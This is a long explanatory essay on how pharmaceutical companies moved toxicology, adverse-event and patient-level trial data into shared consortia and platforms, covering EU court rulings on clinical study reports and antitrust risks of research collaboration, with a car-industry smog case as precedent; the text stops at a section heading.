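Drug companies started sharing what they knew about toxicity several years before they let rivals test their compounds. They began with laboratory methods in 2006, and by 2023 some were exchanging records of individual animals. During that time they learned to split a safety record so that rivals could use part of it without seeing which drug it came from. They haven't done this for warning signs in drugs still in trials.

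### Laboratory methods, 2006

A company can test whether a compound harms the kidneys by giving it to rats and measuring certain proteins in their urine. Large companies had each developed tests like this in private. In 2006 the FDA and the Critical Path Institute formed the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium with five of the largest American drug companies. The companies would share "internally developed laboratory methods" for predicting safety before human trials, according to C-Path's *FDA Release*.

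A method is easy to share because it reveals nothing about the compounds a company has used it on. Members can compare two kidney tests using chemicals known to be toxic, such as the cancer drug cisplatin. The announcement covers only methods, so each company could keep the results for its own drug candidates private. In 2008 American and European regulators accepted seven of the consortium's urine tests for kidney damage in rats. According to C-Path, the consortium also agreed to work with SAFE-T, a European project with similar aims.

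### Reactions to approved drugs, 2007

The next step, which concerned harm to patients, was the International Serious Adverse Events Consortium (iSAEC), which announced its formation on 27 September 2007 in *FDA, Leading Pharma Companies Launch Global Collaboration to Research Genetic Markers* (2007). The trade magazine MM+M listed seven founding companies: Abbott, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Pfizer, Roche, Sanofi-Aventis and Wyeth. Contreras and Vertinsky count six. Takeda, Novartis, Daiichi Sankyo and the Wellcome Trust joined later. Slides from the International SAE Consortium (2009) give a total of 11 members in January 2009, which fits seven founders better than six.

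iSAEC and the Biomarkers Consortium each took at least 18 months to set up, according to Aidan Power of Pfizer, who said the political work comes before the science (Institute of Medicine, *Establishing Precompetitive Collaborations to Stimulate Genomics-Driven Product Development*, 2011).

iSAEC first studied liver injury caused by drugs and Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe reaction in which the skin blisters and peels. Researchers look for the causes of such reactions by comparing DNA from patients who had one with DNA from people who didn't, in search of variants that are much more common among the injured. Academic networks that collect cases of drug injury, including a Spanish one for liver injury, contributed to the work.

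In 2009 the consortium published its finding that people with an immune-system gene variant called HLA-B 5701 were more likely than others to suffer liver injury from the antibiotic flucloxacillin (BioCentury, 2010). A second phase, which began in 2010, looked for rarer variants behind liver injury from another antibiotic, co-amoxiclav, and behind a dangerous loss of white blood cells in people taking clozapine, a schizophrenia drug. The consortium also planned a research network for sudden allergic reactions.

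The SNP Consortium had published a map of human DNA, which contained no information about anyone's products. iSAEC's findings could affect drugs on sale, because a published marker might show doctors which patients should avoid a member's drug. But the members risked little with these three drugs, which had been on the market for decades and were available as cheap generics. iSAEC did not include drugs still in development. The International Serious Adverse Events Consortium's *Unique Public/Private Partnership Expands Research to Identify Predictive Genetic Markers*, which announced the second phase, describes the subject as reactions to "existing medications".

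According to MDedge, iSAEC promised to release all its data to the public. Its contracts bar members and academic collaborators from patenting the genetic associations they find with its support. It also files defensive patent applications on the markers, as the SNP Consortium did. Anyone who uses the data must agree not to patent markers or associations found in or derived from the data, or seek any other patent that would block access. A company could still patent a new antibiotic that avoids the liver injury, but not the link between the injury and the gene variant.

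The consortium notified the US government under the NCRPA and adopted an antitrust policy, which it had amended by February 2008. The policy bans members from exchanging competitive information. Whether a member can vote depends on what it contributes, and each voting member has one seat on the board. Contreras and Vertinsky say the promise to keep results public eases antitrust concerns and supports the consortium's status as a tax-exempt charity. Contreras was iSAEC's lawyer, so this account of the consortium's legal reasoning is informed, but it does not have the authority of a ruling.

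### Old animal studies, 2010

The eTOX project began in 2010. Thirteen companies contributed archived results of animal studies on their own compounds. *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* (Cases, Briggs and colleagues, 2014) describes the four tiers into which each company sorted its data.

| Tier | What the other members could see |
|---|---|
| Public | The compound's structure and all available data, which outsiders could also request |
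| Non-confidential | The structure and the toxicology results |
| Confidential | The toxicology results, but not the structure or how the drug works |
| Private | Nothing |

An honest broker held the hidden part of the confidential tier. People building prediction models could use it if they signed a secrecy agreement. A company could check the project's models itself, using its private data. All partners promised not to try to work out the hidden structures.

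In 2012, *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* estimated that companies could fully share about 20% of data sets. By August 2014 the database covered 1,403 substances, of which 515, or 37%, were confidential. The non-confidential share looks higher in the 2014 count partly because that count includes only substances that companies had chosen to contribute.

### Records without the drug, from 2017

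eTOX's successor, eTRANSAFE, began in 2017 and took in 6,500 of the old studies. It also asked for data in the electronic format that the FDA had required for new drug submissions since December 2016, and for clinical safety information. Companies gave it some of the periodic reports they send regulators about side effects of drugs on the market.

*The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* (Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that companies contributed animal data to eTRANSAFE faster than they had to eTOX, but halfway through the project they had classified 91% of it as unshareable within the consortium. The partners therefore explored "partial data sharing", in which a company would release a study's results without its own name or the compound's name, structure, target or intended use. This approach resembles eTOX's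 confidential tier but removes more information.

Even when a study doesn't identify the drug, researchers can use it to compare how often rats and dogs develop a certain kind of damage, and a company that comes across a rare finding can ask the study's owner in confidence for more information. Pognan and colleagues also expected the data to become less sensitive over time. They preferred to store restricted data immediately and change its status later, because waiting would mean collecting it all again from the archives.

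*eTRANSAFE* (Sarntivijai, Blomberg and colleagues, 2022) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. The more data a company contributes, the more risk it takes, so each does best by giving little and using what the others give. The paper recommends a single legal agreement, approved by senior managers, instead of separate permission for each study. That would make sharing easier, though it wouldn't stop a company from holding back its best data.

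TransCelerate entered the field through BioCelerate, its preclinical research arm, which Sarntivijai and colleagues list with eTOX and eTRANSAFE as a toxicology data-sharing initiative. Since 2018, BioCelerate has also worked with the FDA on ways to analyse many animal studies together. According to *sendigR*, an article about software for such analyses, the agency holds more than 10,000 data sets in a standard format, but companies apply it inconsistently. Companies can share this kind of software without showing one another any results.

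### Control animals, from 2023

A typical toxicology study has three groups of animals that receive different doses and a control group that receives no drug. If each group has 20 rats, a company that could reuse control data from earlier studies would need 60 rats instead of 80. Several eTRANSAFE companies began pooling control data in 2023, and a new project, VICT3R, took over the work in September 2024.

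VICT3R has 37 partner organisations, and after a year its database held more than 100,000 control-animal records, according to CORDIS's *Developing and implementing VIrtual Control groups to reducE animal use in toxicology*. The database excludes results from animals that received a drug. Only partners can use it, and Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona acts as honest broker.

In March 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published a draft opinion accepting these "virtual control groups" only for small rat studies that help a company choose doses for its main rat studies. EMA's *Draft Qualification opinion for Virtual Control Groups* (2026) describes how the partners reanalysed eight old rat studies with virtual controls. Some findings disappeared and others appeared, but the highest dose without harmful effects never changed. The consultation on the draft closed on 12 May 2026. The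 project was also preparing a submission to the FDA.

The opinion covers the method but not the shared database, and it lets a company use control data from its own files. The VICT3R consortium's *Standard Operating Procedure for the Implementation of Virtual Control Groups* advises drawing virtual controls from the same test facility, strain and supplier as the treated animals. Control data from a rival's rats are therefore most useful when both companies hired the same outside laboratory. A company with its own laboratory may get most of what it needs from its own past studies, and could adopt the method without sharing data.

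Control data can also reveal what a company is developing. The records include the route of dosing, the length of the study and the year it started. If a company's laboratory ran a nine-month inhalation study in dogs, a rival could infer that the company had an inhaled drug for long-term use. The broker can replace the names of laboratories with codes, but if only two companies work on inhaled drugs, a rival could still guess which one ran the study.

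### What let the data cross

Drug approval made it easier to share safety data in iSAEC's case. Once a drug is on sale, doctors report its side effects and rivals can read about them, so a joint study mainly adds information about who is at risk. Abandoning a drug made sharing easier to a lesser extent, because a company may drop one molecule and keep working on related ones. For this reason, Briggs, Barber and colleagues (2014) say in *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* that companies may not want to reveal the chemistry of failed compounds. eTOX's need for a confidential tier also suggests that abandonment alone was not enough to make companies share openly.

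Sharing only control-group data protects a drug more reliably, because the control animals never received it. This explains VICT3R and part of the appeal of eTRANSAFE's stripped records, but not anything before them.

Regulators' acceptance came too late to have started the sharing. Companies agreed to share test methods in 2006, and regulators accepted the first of them in 2008. Companies pooled control data in 2023, three years before EMA's draft opinion. The hope of acceptance probably mattered, especially for the kidney tests, which companies wanted to use in their submissions. For VICT3R, acceptance could even weaken the reason to share, because a company may now use its own controls.

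Good experience with earlier projects seems to have made the companies more willing to share data. Sarntivijai and colleagues credit eTOX with building a culture of trust, and the faster contributions to eTRANSAFE fit that. But the companies still kept 91% of those contributions from one another, so they may have come to trust the broker more than one another. The lack of visible harm is also weak evidence that sharing was safe, because a chemist who recognised a competitor's hidden compound would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

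### Had the data simply lost their value?

A less flattering explanation is that the boundary never moved much, and companies shared data once it was no longer worth protecting. This fits iSAEC's old antibiotics well. It also fits the 91% figure if, as seems likely, eTRANSAFE's electronic records were newer than eTOX's paper reports. Pognan and colleagues assume much the same thing when they plan to release data as it becomes less sensitive.

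The explanation works less well for control animals. VICT3R's procedure suggests using controls from about the last five years, so companies can't contribute only old records. But control data probably never had much competitive value, so sharing recent records doesn't prove that companies became more generous. eTOX is a better counterexample, because some companies shared structures from abandoned projects even though someone might find a new use for them.

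The best way to distinguish the two explanations would be to measure how long companies wait before sharing. Suppose a company in 2012 typically released a study ten years after dropping the compound. If it still waited ten years in 2022, its archive had grown but its boundary hadn't moved. If it waited only four years, something other than the age of the data had changed. The comparison would need to match compounds by patent status and by whether the company was still developing related compounds.

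Some of the records needed to calculate the delays should exist, because eTOX required each company to submit a monthly worksheet listing every report, the date the company cleared it and whether it was confidential. If the broker also had the dates of the studies and of the decisions to drop each compound, it could calculate the delays without revealing any structures. Until someone does this, loss of value remains the simpler explanation for why companies shared most of the data about particular compounds. It can't explain why they shared test methods, which they still wanted to use.

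### Warnings about drugs still in trials

Suppose Companies A and B are testing drugs against the same target, and three of A's patients develop signs of liver damage. A must tell regulators and the doctors running its trials about serious, unexpected reactions that its drug may have caused. It doesn't normally tell B, whose patients may face the same danger. The FDA may have both companies' files and can question B or halt its trial, but it generally has to keep each company's secrets from the other.

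Companies that are partners on the same drug do exchange safety reports, under contracts that set deadlines. TransCelerate surveyed 20 member companies about these deadlines, asking each for data from up to 30 contracts, and published only anonymous, combined figures, according to *Pharmacovigilance Agreements*. Members therefore learned how quickly other companies pass on safety reports, but not what the reports contained. Platforms for sharing clinical trial data have also been cautious. *Perspective on Data‐Sharing Requirements for the Necessary Evolution of Drug Development* describes two prominent examples as handling "low‐risk postapproval data only".

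What helped move other safety data inside the boundary is of little use here. The drug is neither approved nor abandoned, and the warning comes from patients who took it, so sharing only control-group data would leave it out. Regulators already receive the reports by law, so they don't need a consortium to collect them. An honest broker could tell every member that a drug against a certain target had injured patients' livers, without naming the company, but if only A and B were working on that target, B would know at once that A's trial was in trouble.

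## Moving patient-level trial data inside the boundary

When a trial ends, the company holds two kinds of record that a rival might want. The clinical study report, which the company writes for regulators, runs to hundreds or thousands of pages and sets out the trial's design, methods and summary results. Patient-level data are the records behind that report, with each participant's age, dose, test results and side effects at every visit. Companies used to defend both as trade secrets. Regulators and courts have since opened many of the reports to the public. Researchers can also apply to analyse patient-level data from thousands of trials, though companies still have a say in most of these requests.

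### Pooling the patients who got no drug

Companies first pooled the records of control groups, whose patients receive a placebo or the usual treatment. In 2008 C-Path brought together companies working on Alzheimer's disease. A company planning a trial needs to know how fast untreated patients decline, because that affects how many patients it must recruit and how long it must follow them. Each company had placebo records from its own trials, but none had enough to describe the disease well.

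*Development of a unified clinical trial database for Alzheimer's disease* (Neville et al., 2015) describes the first version, to which nine organisations gave control-group data on about 6,500 people from 24 trials. The size of the current version is less clear. C-Path's *Critical Path For Alzheimer's Disease (CPAD) Database* gives a total of 12,811 patients in 36 trials, but the 42 datasets in its table add up to 16,434 participants. The table counts some patients twice because three of the datasets are extension studies, which follow people from an earlier trial. Without the extensions there are still 13,884 patients in 39 trials, so the lower total may be out of date. C-Path (2021) announced a still larger figure of more than 21,000 records, but that included observational studies.

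The table also shows that some companies now share data from more than their control groups. Eli Lilly's EXPEDITION3 trial enrolled 2,129 people, and the database has records for 1,072 of them, the size of the placebo group. Lundbeck's STARSHINE trial enrolled 933 people, and the database has records for all of them. Both companies' drugs had failed. With no product to protect, Lundbeck had less reason than most companies to withhold its treated patients' records.

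C-Path's agreements with contributors require it to hide which trial each record came from, and it also removes the exact names of the test drugs. It warns that this causes problems for researchers who need details of a trial's design. Users may still be able to identify a trial, however. If the records include a code number for each study, a user can count the patients under each code and look for the matching total in C-Path's table. For example, only one trial has 1,072 participants. Identifying the trial hardly matters for placebo patients, since their records reveal almost nothing about how the drug works.

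Pooled data from placebo patients can still help a competitor. *Assessment of clinical and neuroimaging efficacy of treatment targeting tau pathology* used these patients as the comparison group for hydromethylthionine, an experimental Alzheimer's drug whose own trial had given its control patients small doses of a related compound. The researchers matched the two groups on characteristics such as age, sex and a gene variant linked to the disease. They finished their analysis plan on 19 November 2024 and received the data a week later, so they couldn't adjust the plan to suit the results. The other companies' data gave a competitor evidence it would otherwise have needed another trial to get, without revealing their secrets.

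TransCelerate started a similar scheme for placebo and standard-treatment data around 2015, when it had 20 member companies (Brennan, *TransCelerate CEO, leaders offer update on industry group’s activities*). Use of its data-sharing platform more than doubled in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *TransCelerate Highlights Digital Momentum and Global Collaboration in 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which does not give the starting level.

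### Scans from patients who took the drug

The Biomarkers Consortium went further with Vol-PACT, a project on measuring tumours that it launched in 2017. Doctors judge whether a cancer drug is working largely from scans. Under the usual standard, called RECIST, they add up the longest diameters of a few tumours and generally count the cancer as worse once the total has grown by 20%. Suppose a round tumour grows from 30 to 36 millimetres across. It has only just reached that limit, but its volume has risen by 73%:

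$$\left(\frac{36}{30}\right)^3\approx 1.73$$

Measuring volume by computer might therefore reveal growth or a drug's effect sooner than measuring diameter by hand. The project could not test this with the diameters companies had already recorded, so it needed the original scans.

*Vol-PACT* (Dercle, Connors, Tang and colleagues, 2018) sets out the conditions for sharing trial data. The team accepted only completed randomised trials with more than 300 patients and tumours that were easy to measure. The company supplying the data and an ethics board had to approve each transfer, and the scans went to an academic laboratory. FNIH's *Biomarkers Consortium* page on the project lists five companies and ten trials, with twelve trials expected by the end. In December 2019, Borfitz reported six companies and twelve trials, including data on pembrolizumab, one of Merck's most important cancer drugs.

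Merck was sharing scans from patients who had taken a drug it was still selling, a much bigger step than sharing data from a placebo group. This was tolerable partly because other companies would see the published findings but not the scans, and because the project compared ways of measuring tumours, not drugs. Merck also stood to gain, because Menetski thought that better measurements might cut the size of cancer trials by half or more. The risk was that a new measurement could have made Merck's drug look less effective than the old one had.

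All these projects let the contributing companies choose the question, or at least approve the scheme in advance. None let outsiders who doubted a company's results check them.

### Campaigners, GSK and the industry's principles

The demand for trial data came from researchers who reviewed medical evidence. In 2007 two researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen asked EMA for the clinical study reports on two anti-obesity drugs. EMA refused, saying the reports were commercially confidential. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who sided with them, and in 2010 EMA agreed to release the reports. *Europe's drug regulator wins court backing for data transparency policy* (Dyer, 2020) recounts that in the same year EMA also dropped its general presumption that such documents were confidential.

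Another group of Cochrane reviewers spent more than three years asking Roche for its full reports on Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments had stockpiled at great expense, and received them in 2013. Their review the next year found that the drug shortened symptoms in adults by less than a day, but found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. In January 2013 doctors, researchers and the *BMJ* launched the AllTrials campaign. It wanted companies to register every trial and report its full methods and results, but did not ask them to publish patient-level data.

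GSK nevertheless promised in October 2012 to let researchers analyse anonymised patient-level data from its trials. That July, it had agreed to pay $3 billion to settle US charges and claims, including that it had failed to report safety data on a diabetes drug. In May 2013 it opened a website where researchers could request data, with an independent panel to review the requests. Other companies joined in January 2014, and the site became Clinical Study Data Request (CSDR).

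Meanwhile, in June 2013, EMA published a draft policy that went further. EMA would release the clinical reports behind new approvals and give researchers controlled access to patient-level data. The main American and European industry associations, PhRMA and EFPIA, responded by planning to mobilise patient groups to express concern about outsiders reusing trial data, according to a leaked memo that the *Guardian* reported in July. A few days after the report, they also published their own *Principles for Responsible Clinical Trial Data Sharing*.

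Under the principles, which took effect in January 2014, companies promised to share patient-level data with qualified researchers on request, for medicines and uses newly approved in both the United States and the European Union. Each company would have a review board that included outside scientists or doctors. Researchers had to submit an analysis plan and disclose conflicts of interest, including any "potential competitive use of the data". The companies also promised to publish at least the summaries of their clinical study reports.

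These commitments were real, but each company applied them on its own. They did not cover drugs that never won approval, and a company could refuse a rival's request for data.

EMA's final policy, adopted in October 2014, covered only the clinical reports and left patient-level data to a second stage, which EMA has yet to carry out. Companies propose what to black out and EMA decides. Anyone can then read the reports online but may not use them to apply for approval of a drug. EMA published the first reports in October 2016, stopped most new publication in 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and resumed in September 2023.

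### Companies go to court over reports

Several companies tried to stop EMA from releasing reports to people who had requested them. In 2013 AbbVie sued over reports on its arthritis drug Humira, and InterMune sued over reports on Esbriet, a treatment for lung scarring. Competitors were among those asking, with UCB requesting the Humira reports and Boehringer Ingelheim the Esbriet ones. A judge of the EU's General Court blocked the releases until the court could rule on the cases, but in November the Court of Justice, which hears appeals, overturned those orders and sent them back to be reconsidered. AbbVie dropped its case in 2014 after agreeing with EMA on what to black out, and InterMune later withdrew too, so the court did not rule in either case on whether the reports were confidential.

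Two other companies kept trying to stop EMA from releasing their reports. PTC Therapeutics' was a clinical study report on Translarna, its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and MSD's were toxicology reports on a flea and tick treatment for dogs. According to the law firm Fieldfisher, a competitor had asked for PTC's report. EMA had already removed some passages, such as dates that might have identified someone and details of how PTC measured the drug in patients' blood. Both companies argued that EMA should have presumed each entire report to be confidential.

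PTC and MSD lost in the General Court in 2018 and in the Court of Justice on 22 January 2020. EU law gives the public a right to documents that EU bodies hold, except those whose release would harm someone's commercial interests. In some fields, such as merger investigations, the courts had let officials presume that a whole class of documents fell under this exception. PTC and MSD wanted the same presumption for drug applications. The Court of Justice ruled that an agency may rely on such a presumption but never has to, and that EMA was free to judge each report by its contents.

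Without the presumption, the companies had to show which passages would harm them and how. According to EMA's summary of the rulings, a company must prove "the risk of a concrete harm". PTC had argued that its report would give rivals a road map for developing a similar drug, but had not tied this to particular passages. The General Court had also noted that EU law already stops a rival from relying on another company's data to win approval in the first years after a drug is authorised.

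Gerard Hogan, the Advocate General who advised the court, made the best argument for the companies' side. He thought EMA should presume the reports confidential, partly because a rival could use them to seek approval in countries outside the EU that don't protect such data. *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* (Bore, 2020) says his opinion surprised many observers when it appeared in September 2019. The judges didn't follow it. The danger is plausible, but it depends on the country and on what the report contains, and the court wanted companies to supply that sort of detail.

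The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on "toxicology reports and a clinical study report", and its decisions gave nobody access to patient-level data. They would be a poor guide to a case about such data, because a judge would have to weigh patients' privacy as well as commercial harm. But companies that had hoped to treat whole reports as trade secrets now had to justify keeping each passage confidential.

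### How a request for patient-level data works

The largest platform is Vivli, an American nonprofit that opened in 2018. A researcher searches its list of trials and submits a research plan. After a preliminary check, the company that ran each trial considers whether to share the data. An independent committee then reviews the plan, unless the company has its own approved system of review. The researcher's university signs a contract, and the researcher usually analyses a company's data on a secure system that doesn't allow downloads. But universities that contribute trials can use Vivli's *Academic Data Contributor Data Use Agreement*, which lets researchers copy the data to their own computers.

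The standard contract (Vivli, 2025) limits researchers to the analysis in the approved plan and forbids them from trying to identify patients. Anyone who learns something new about a drug's risks must tell Vivli within 24 hours, and Vivli passes it on to the company. Researchers must also send any paper to Vivli 30 days before submitting it. They may ignore the company's comments on the science, but they must remove its confidential information if the company requires it. That information includes the anonymised patient-level data, so the company still claims the records as confidential after sharing them.

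The terms on inventions would put off most rivals. The university owns whatever it discovers, but the company that supplied the data gets a permanent free licence to use the discovery with its own compounds. It also has 180 days to open talks on an exclusive licence. If researchers found a blood marker that predicts who will respond to a psoriasis drug, the drug's owner could use the marker at once, while a competitor might wait nearly a year to learn whether it could get a licence. Vivli negotiated these terms with the companies, and researchers can't change them.

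The Yale University Open Data Access Project, or YODA, gives companies less control. It began when the medical device maker Medtronic asked for an independent review of one of its products. The project then consulted regulators, companies, researchers and patients about sharing data more widely. Some feared that people would misuse the data for commercial purposes or lawsuits, but the patients supported sharing as long as nobody could identify them, according to the National Academies' *Sharing Health Data* (2022). Johnson & Johnson joined in 2014 and gave YODA full authority to decide requests for data from its drug trials. YODA refuses requests meant for litigation or commercial use.

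### What the figures show

| Platform | Date | Trials listed | Requests | Approved | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivli | October 2026 | 8,711 | 2,233 | 1,054 | 646 |
| CSDR | April 2024 | 3,072 | 757 | 484 | 129 |
| YODA | January 2026 | More than 500 | – | – | Hundreds |

The figures come from Vivli (2026), CSDR's *Metrics* (2024) and Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* (2026), which gives no exact count of papers. Adding the rows could count some trials more than once, because some companies have listed trials on more than one platform.

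Researchers use the platforms far more than they did at first. The Duke Clinical Research Institute (2016) found that researchers had requested only 15.5% of the more than 3,000 trials available on three early platforms. Vivli alone now reports 5,566 "studies accessed", although that total may include some trials more than once.

Vivli has also been denying a larger share of requests. Clinical Research News' *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (2022) reports that by November 2022 Vivli had received about 621 requests, approved 342 and denied 62, an approval rate of 85% among those decided. Since then it has approved 712 and denied 219, a rate of 76%. Researchers have also withdrawn 865 requests, three times the number Vivli records as denied. Some will have run out of time or money, and others may have given up after a company raised objections.

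Vivli publishes its refusals with the reasons, which the consortia's project committees mostly don't do. The list Vivli (2026) posted in April has 15 entries under "potential conflict of interest, and a potential competitive risk", six of them from AbbVie. In one case AbbVie withheld seven trials from a study that would have pooled data on treatments for ulcerative colitis. In another 25 entries, the research would have competed with the company's own plans to publish, and in 19 the company judged the aim to be commercial or connected with a lawsuit.

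Probably more than fifteen of the refusals protect a company's market position. The firm Altis Labs asked several companies for data on solid tumours. Bayer refused, citing competitive risk, while Astellas, AstraZeneca and Bristol Myers Squibb refused the same request, saying it fell outside their sharing policies. The largest category, with more than 70 entries, covers "legal, contractual or consent provisions", and over half of those entries are Roche's. Many of these reasons must be genuine, since patients in older trials may never have agreed to let anyone else use their data, but outsiders can't check.

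CSDR's record shows that companies can withhold data before anyone files a request. CSDR stopped only two of 757 proposals because of a conflict of interest or competitive risk. But researchers had also asked about 1,791 trials that weren't on its list, and companies said no to 1,034 of them, so those requests never reached the stage of a formal refusal.

### A right that rivals could use

The European Union has created another route, which doesn't depend on the company's consent. Regulation 2025/327 set up the European Health Data Space and came into force on 26 March 2025. From March 2031, companies that hold clinical trial data will have to make them available for approved research. A national "health data access body" decides whether to grant each applicant a permit. Users then work on a secure system and can take away only results that identify nobody.

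The regulation allows commercial research. It bans uses such as advertising or setting someone's insurance premium, but its definition of scientific research includes developing new products. A drug company could therefore apply for a competitor's patient-level data, a request that Vivli or YODA would probably refuse.

Data that contains trade secrets isn't exempt. The company holding the data must tell the access body which parts contain trade secrets or other protected material, and justify the protection it wants. The body can then impose conditions, such as a contract or technical limits on what the user sees. It must refuse access if these measures can't adequately control a serious risk to the company's rights. The applicant can complain about a refusal.

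Suppose Company B is developing a psoriasis drug and wants Company A's trial records to choose its dose. A objects that the records include results from an unpublished blood test, which it is using to select patients for its next drug. The access body might remove those results and let B see the rest. But A could answer that the timing of patients' responses would still help B copy A's dosing schedule. Nobody can say yet whether that is a serious risk to a trade secret or just ordinary competition, and the answer will decide how far the regulation reaches. If the access bodies reason as the Court of Justice did in 2020, A will have to point to particular data and explain the harm.

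Access to data in the United States has widened in some ways and narrowed in others. Since January 2023 the NIH has expected researchers it funds to plan to share their data by the time they publish or the grant ends, but this doesn't bind companies running their own trials. In 2025 the FDA began publishing its drug rejection letters, starting with more than 200. The letters include the agency's objections, which companies had often described selectively, but no patient-level data. In April 2025 a Justice Department rule restricted the transfer of Americans' health data, even when anonymous, to China, Russia and four other countries it designates as being of concern. Vivli's contract now lets it end a researcher's access if continuing it would break the rule.

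### Who moved the line?

Companies fought to keep the reports confidential, but the Ombudsman, EMA and the courts overruled them. It is fairly clear that no consortium played a significant part.

The patient-level data are a harder case because no European court or regulator forced companies to release them. One reading is that companies changed their minds. The Alzheimer's database was growing before the big platforms existed, and GSK promised to share patient-level data before AllTrials began and eight months before EMA's draft policy. Contreras and Vertinsky also describe firms, as well as governments, pushing collaboration closer to finished products to fill their pipelines and control costs.

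But the timing suggests that companies were also trying to avoid something worse. GSK made its offer three months after its $3 billion settlement. The industry associations published their principles a month after EMA proposed to give access to patient-level data itself, and EMA's final policy left those data out. The principles may have helped persuade EMA that it didn't need to act, although it was also concerned about patients' privacy. Without the threat, companies would probably have kept pooling control groups and data from failed drugs, which served their own research, but it's hard to see why they would have invited outsiders to reanalyse the trials of drugs they were selling.

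Companies also gave one another less access than they gave everyone else. A university researcher can now study patient records from a company's trial, but a competitor who wants the same records to improve its own drug usually cannot get them. In that sense, most patient-level data have not become precompetitive. The new EU regulation is the first serious challenge to this arrangement.

Much trial data is closed to both groups. The industry's principles cover approved medicines, so a company that abandons a drug after phase 2 has no duty under them to share its patient data, even though the data might help a rival avoid repeating the failure. Scans are difficult to share because they can reveal who a patient is, and Vivli's *2025 Progress Report* (2025) calls this a "key obstacle". A full comparison of rival drugs also requires every company to agree to share its data. If one of four makers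 of colitis drugs withholds its trials, researchers can still compare the other three drugs, but they can't tell whether the missing one is better or worse.

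## Recognising when the boundary has failed

A consortium can have sound written rules and still fail in four ways. Rivals may use the meetings to collude, joint work may replace research they would have done in competition, or the group may shut out other firms. Members may also become so cautious that useful sharing stops. Most signs of these failures can also have innocent explanations, so an auditor has to know how to distinguish a real failure from harmless conduct.

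Evidence of collusion comes from what companies do after they meet. Suppose three members drop drugs against the same target within two months. They may have agreed to do so, or each may have read the consortium's results and decided the target was hopeless. If they dropped the drugs before they had the results, the results can't be the reason. Contreras and Vertinsky also warn that members may agree not to innovate in ways that threaten one another's products. This is harder to detect because the only visible effect is a lack of new products.

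Members' own research budgets are the best evidence on whether joint work has replaced competition. Suppose six companies each spend $20 million a year on a disease, then each put $5 million into a consortium and cut their own programmes to $12 million. Total spending falls by 15%, from $120 million to $102 million, but spending on independent research falls by 40%. Some of the lost work may have been duplication. An auditor should compare the cut with what the same companies did in similar diseases without a consortium, and count the approaches they are still pursuing. A fall from nine approaches to eight probably means the companies have removed duplication, but a fall to three means patients have lost some of the benefits of competition.

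Contreras and Vertinsky accept several reasons for limiting a consortium's membership, such as keeping the group manageable or expecting each member to contribute something it needs. They see a problem when companies with market power systematically exclude smaller rivals from both the group and its results. A simple check is whether the reason for refusing an applicant would also have kept out an existing member.

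Excessive caution is the failure that leaves the least evidence. An auditor might find proposals that members withdrew after legal review, or projects that they narrowed until the results would no longer be useful. But a company can also blame competition law for a decision it made for commercial reasons, so an auditor can reasonably ask whether it ever sought a competition authority's view, for instance by requesting a business review letter.

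### What a clean record would prove

Writing in 2016, Contreras and Vertinsky report that almost all recent US challenges over research competition arose in the drug and biotechnology industry, but these mostly concerned mergers, such as the one that created Novartis. Their examples of harmful consortia are hypothetical. There may have been a case against a consortium since then, and an authority may have investigated one and closed the case without announcing it.

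Mergers are easier to police than research consortia. Companies must report large mergers to the US antitrust agencies and wait before completing them, whereas a consortium can file a one-page notice or nothing. The harm from a consortium may also be that a drug was never developed, in which case there are no customers to complain.

Some arithmetic shows how little a lack of cases would prove. Contreras and Vertinsky cite a survey that counted 50 significant collaborations in the industry. Suppose five of them had broken the law and the authorities had a one in ten chance of catching each. The chance that they would have caught none is

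$$0.9^5\approx 0.59$$

If the authorities catch one offender in ten, the chance that 20 offenders all escape is about 12%. A record with no cases would therefore be some evidence against widespread lawbreaking, but it would be unsurprising if only a few consortia had broken the law. If the authorities catch only one offender in 50, the chance that all 20 escape rises to about 67%.

The car industry offers more to learn from, because authorities there did act against rivals who had been working together on pollution.

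### American car makers and smog

The US government had encouraged car makers to develop pollution controls together. In 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had cooperated since as early as 1953 to hold the technology back. Time's *Cooperation or Conspiracy* adds that the suit named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators.

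In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970), the government alleged that car makers had eliminated competition in developing and installing pollution-control equipment, and in buying patents on it from outsiders. The companies had also shared patents under a 1955 agreement. Sharing patents can spread a good invention quickly, but it gives each company less reason to invent anything first. And if car makers agree on what an outside inventor's patent is worth, the inventor has nowhere else to sell it.

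A grand jury had already spent 18 months on the evidence without indicting anyone. In the civil case, the government asked only for an order to stop the conduct, and the case ended in a settlement in October 1969. Los Angeles County, four states and two Chicago aldermen were among those who tried to join the case. Most of those who tried to join wanted triple damages, and an admission of liability would have helped them. The companies refused to make one, and the court approved the settlement without it.

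According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) later replaced those terms with narrower ones. It expressly allowed lawful joint research but banned agreements to delay installing a device or to stop a company from making its own submission to a regulator. For five years, the companies also had to send the Justice Department any agreement to restrict publicity about their research or to value outsiders' patents jointly.

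The case doesn't establish how much delay the companies caused, if any. In the private litigation that followed, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that they weren't trying to prove any specific delay. The 1982 judgment lists technical reports that the companies had prepared or exchanged in the late 1960s, with titles that mention engine idling, fuel evaporation and test procedures. Almost any of them could have come from a legitimate consortium, so an auditor who reads only project titles will learn very little.

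### German car makers and the small tank

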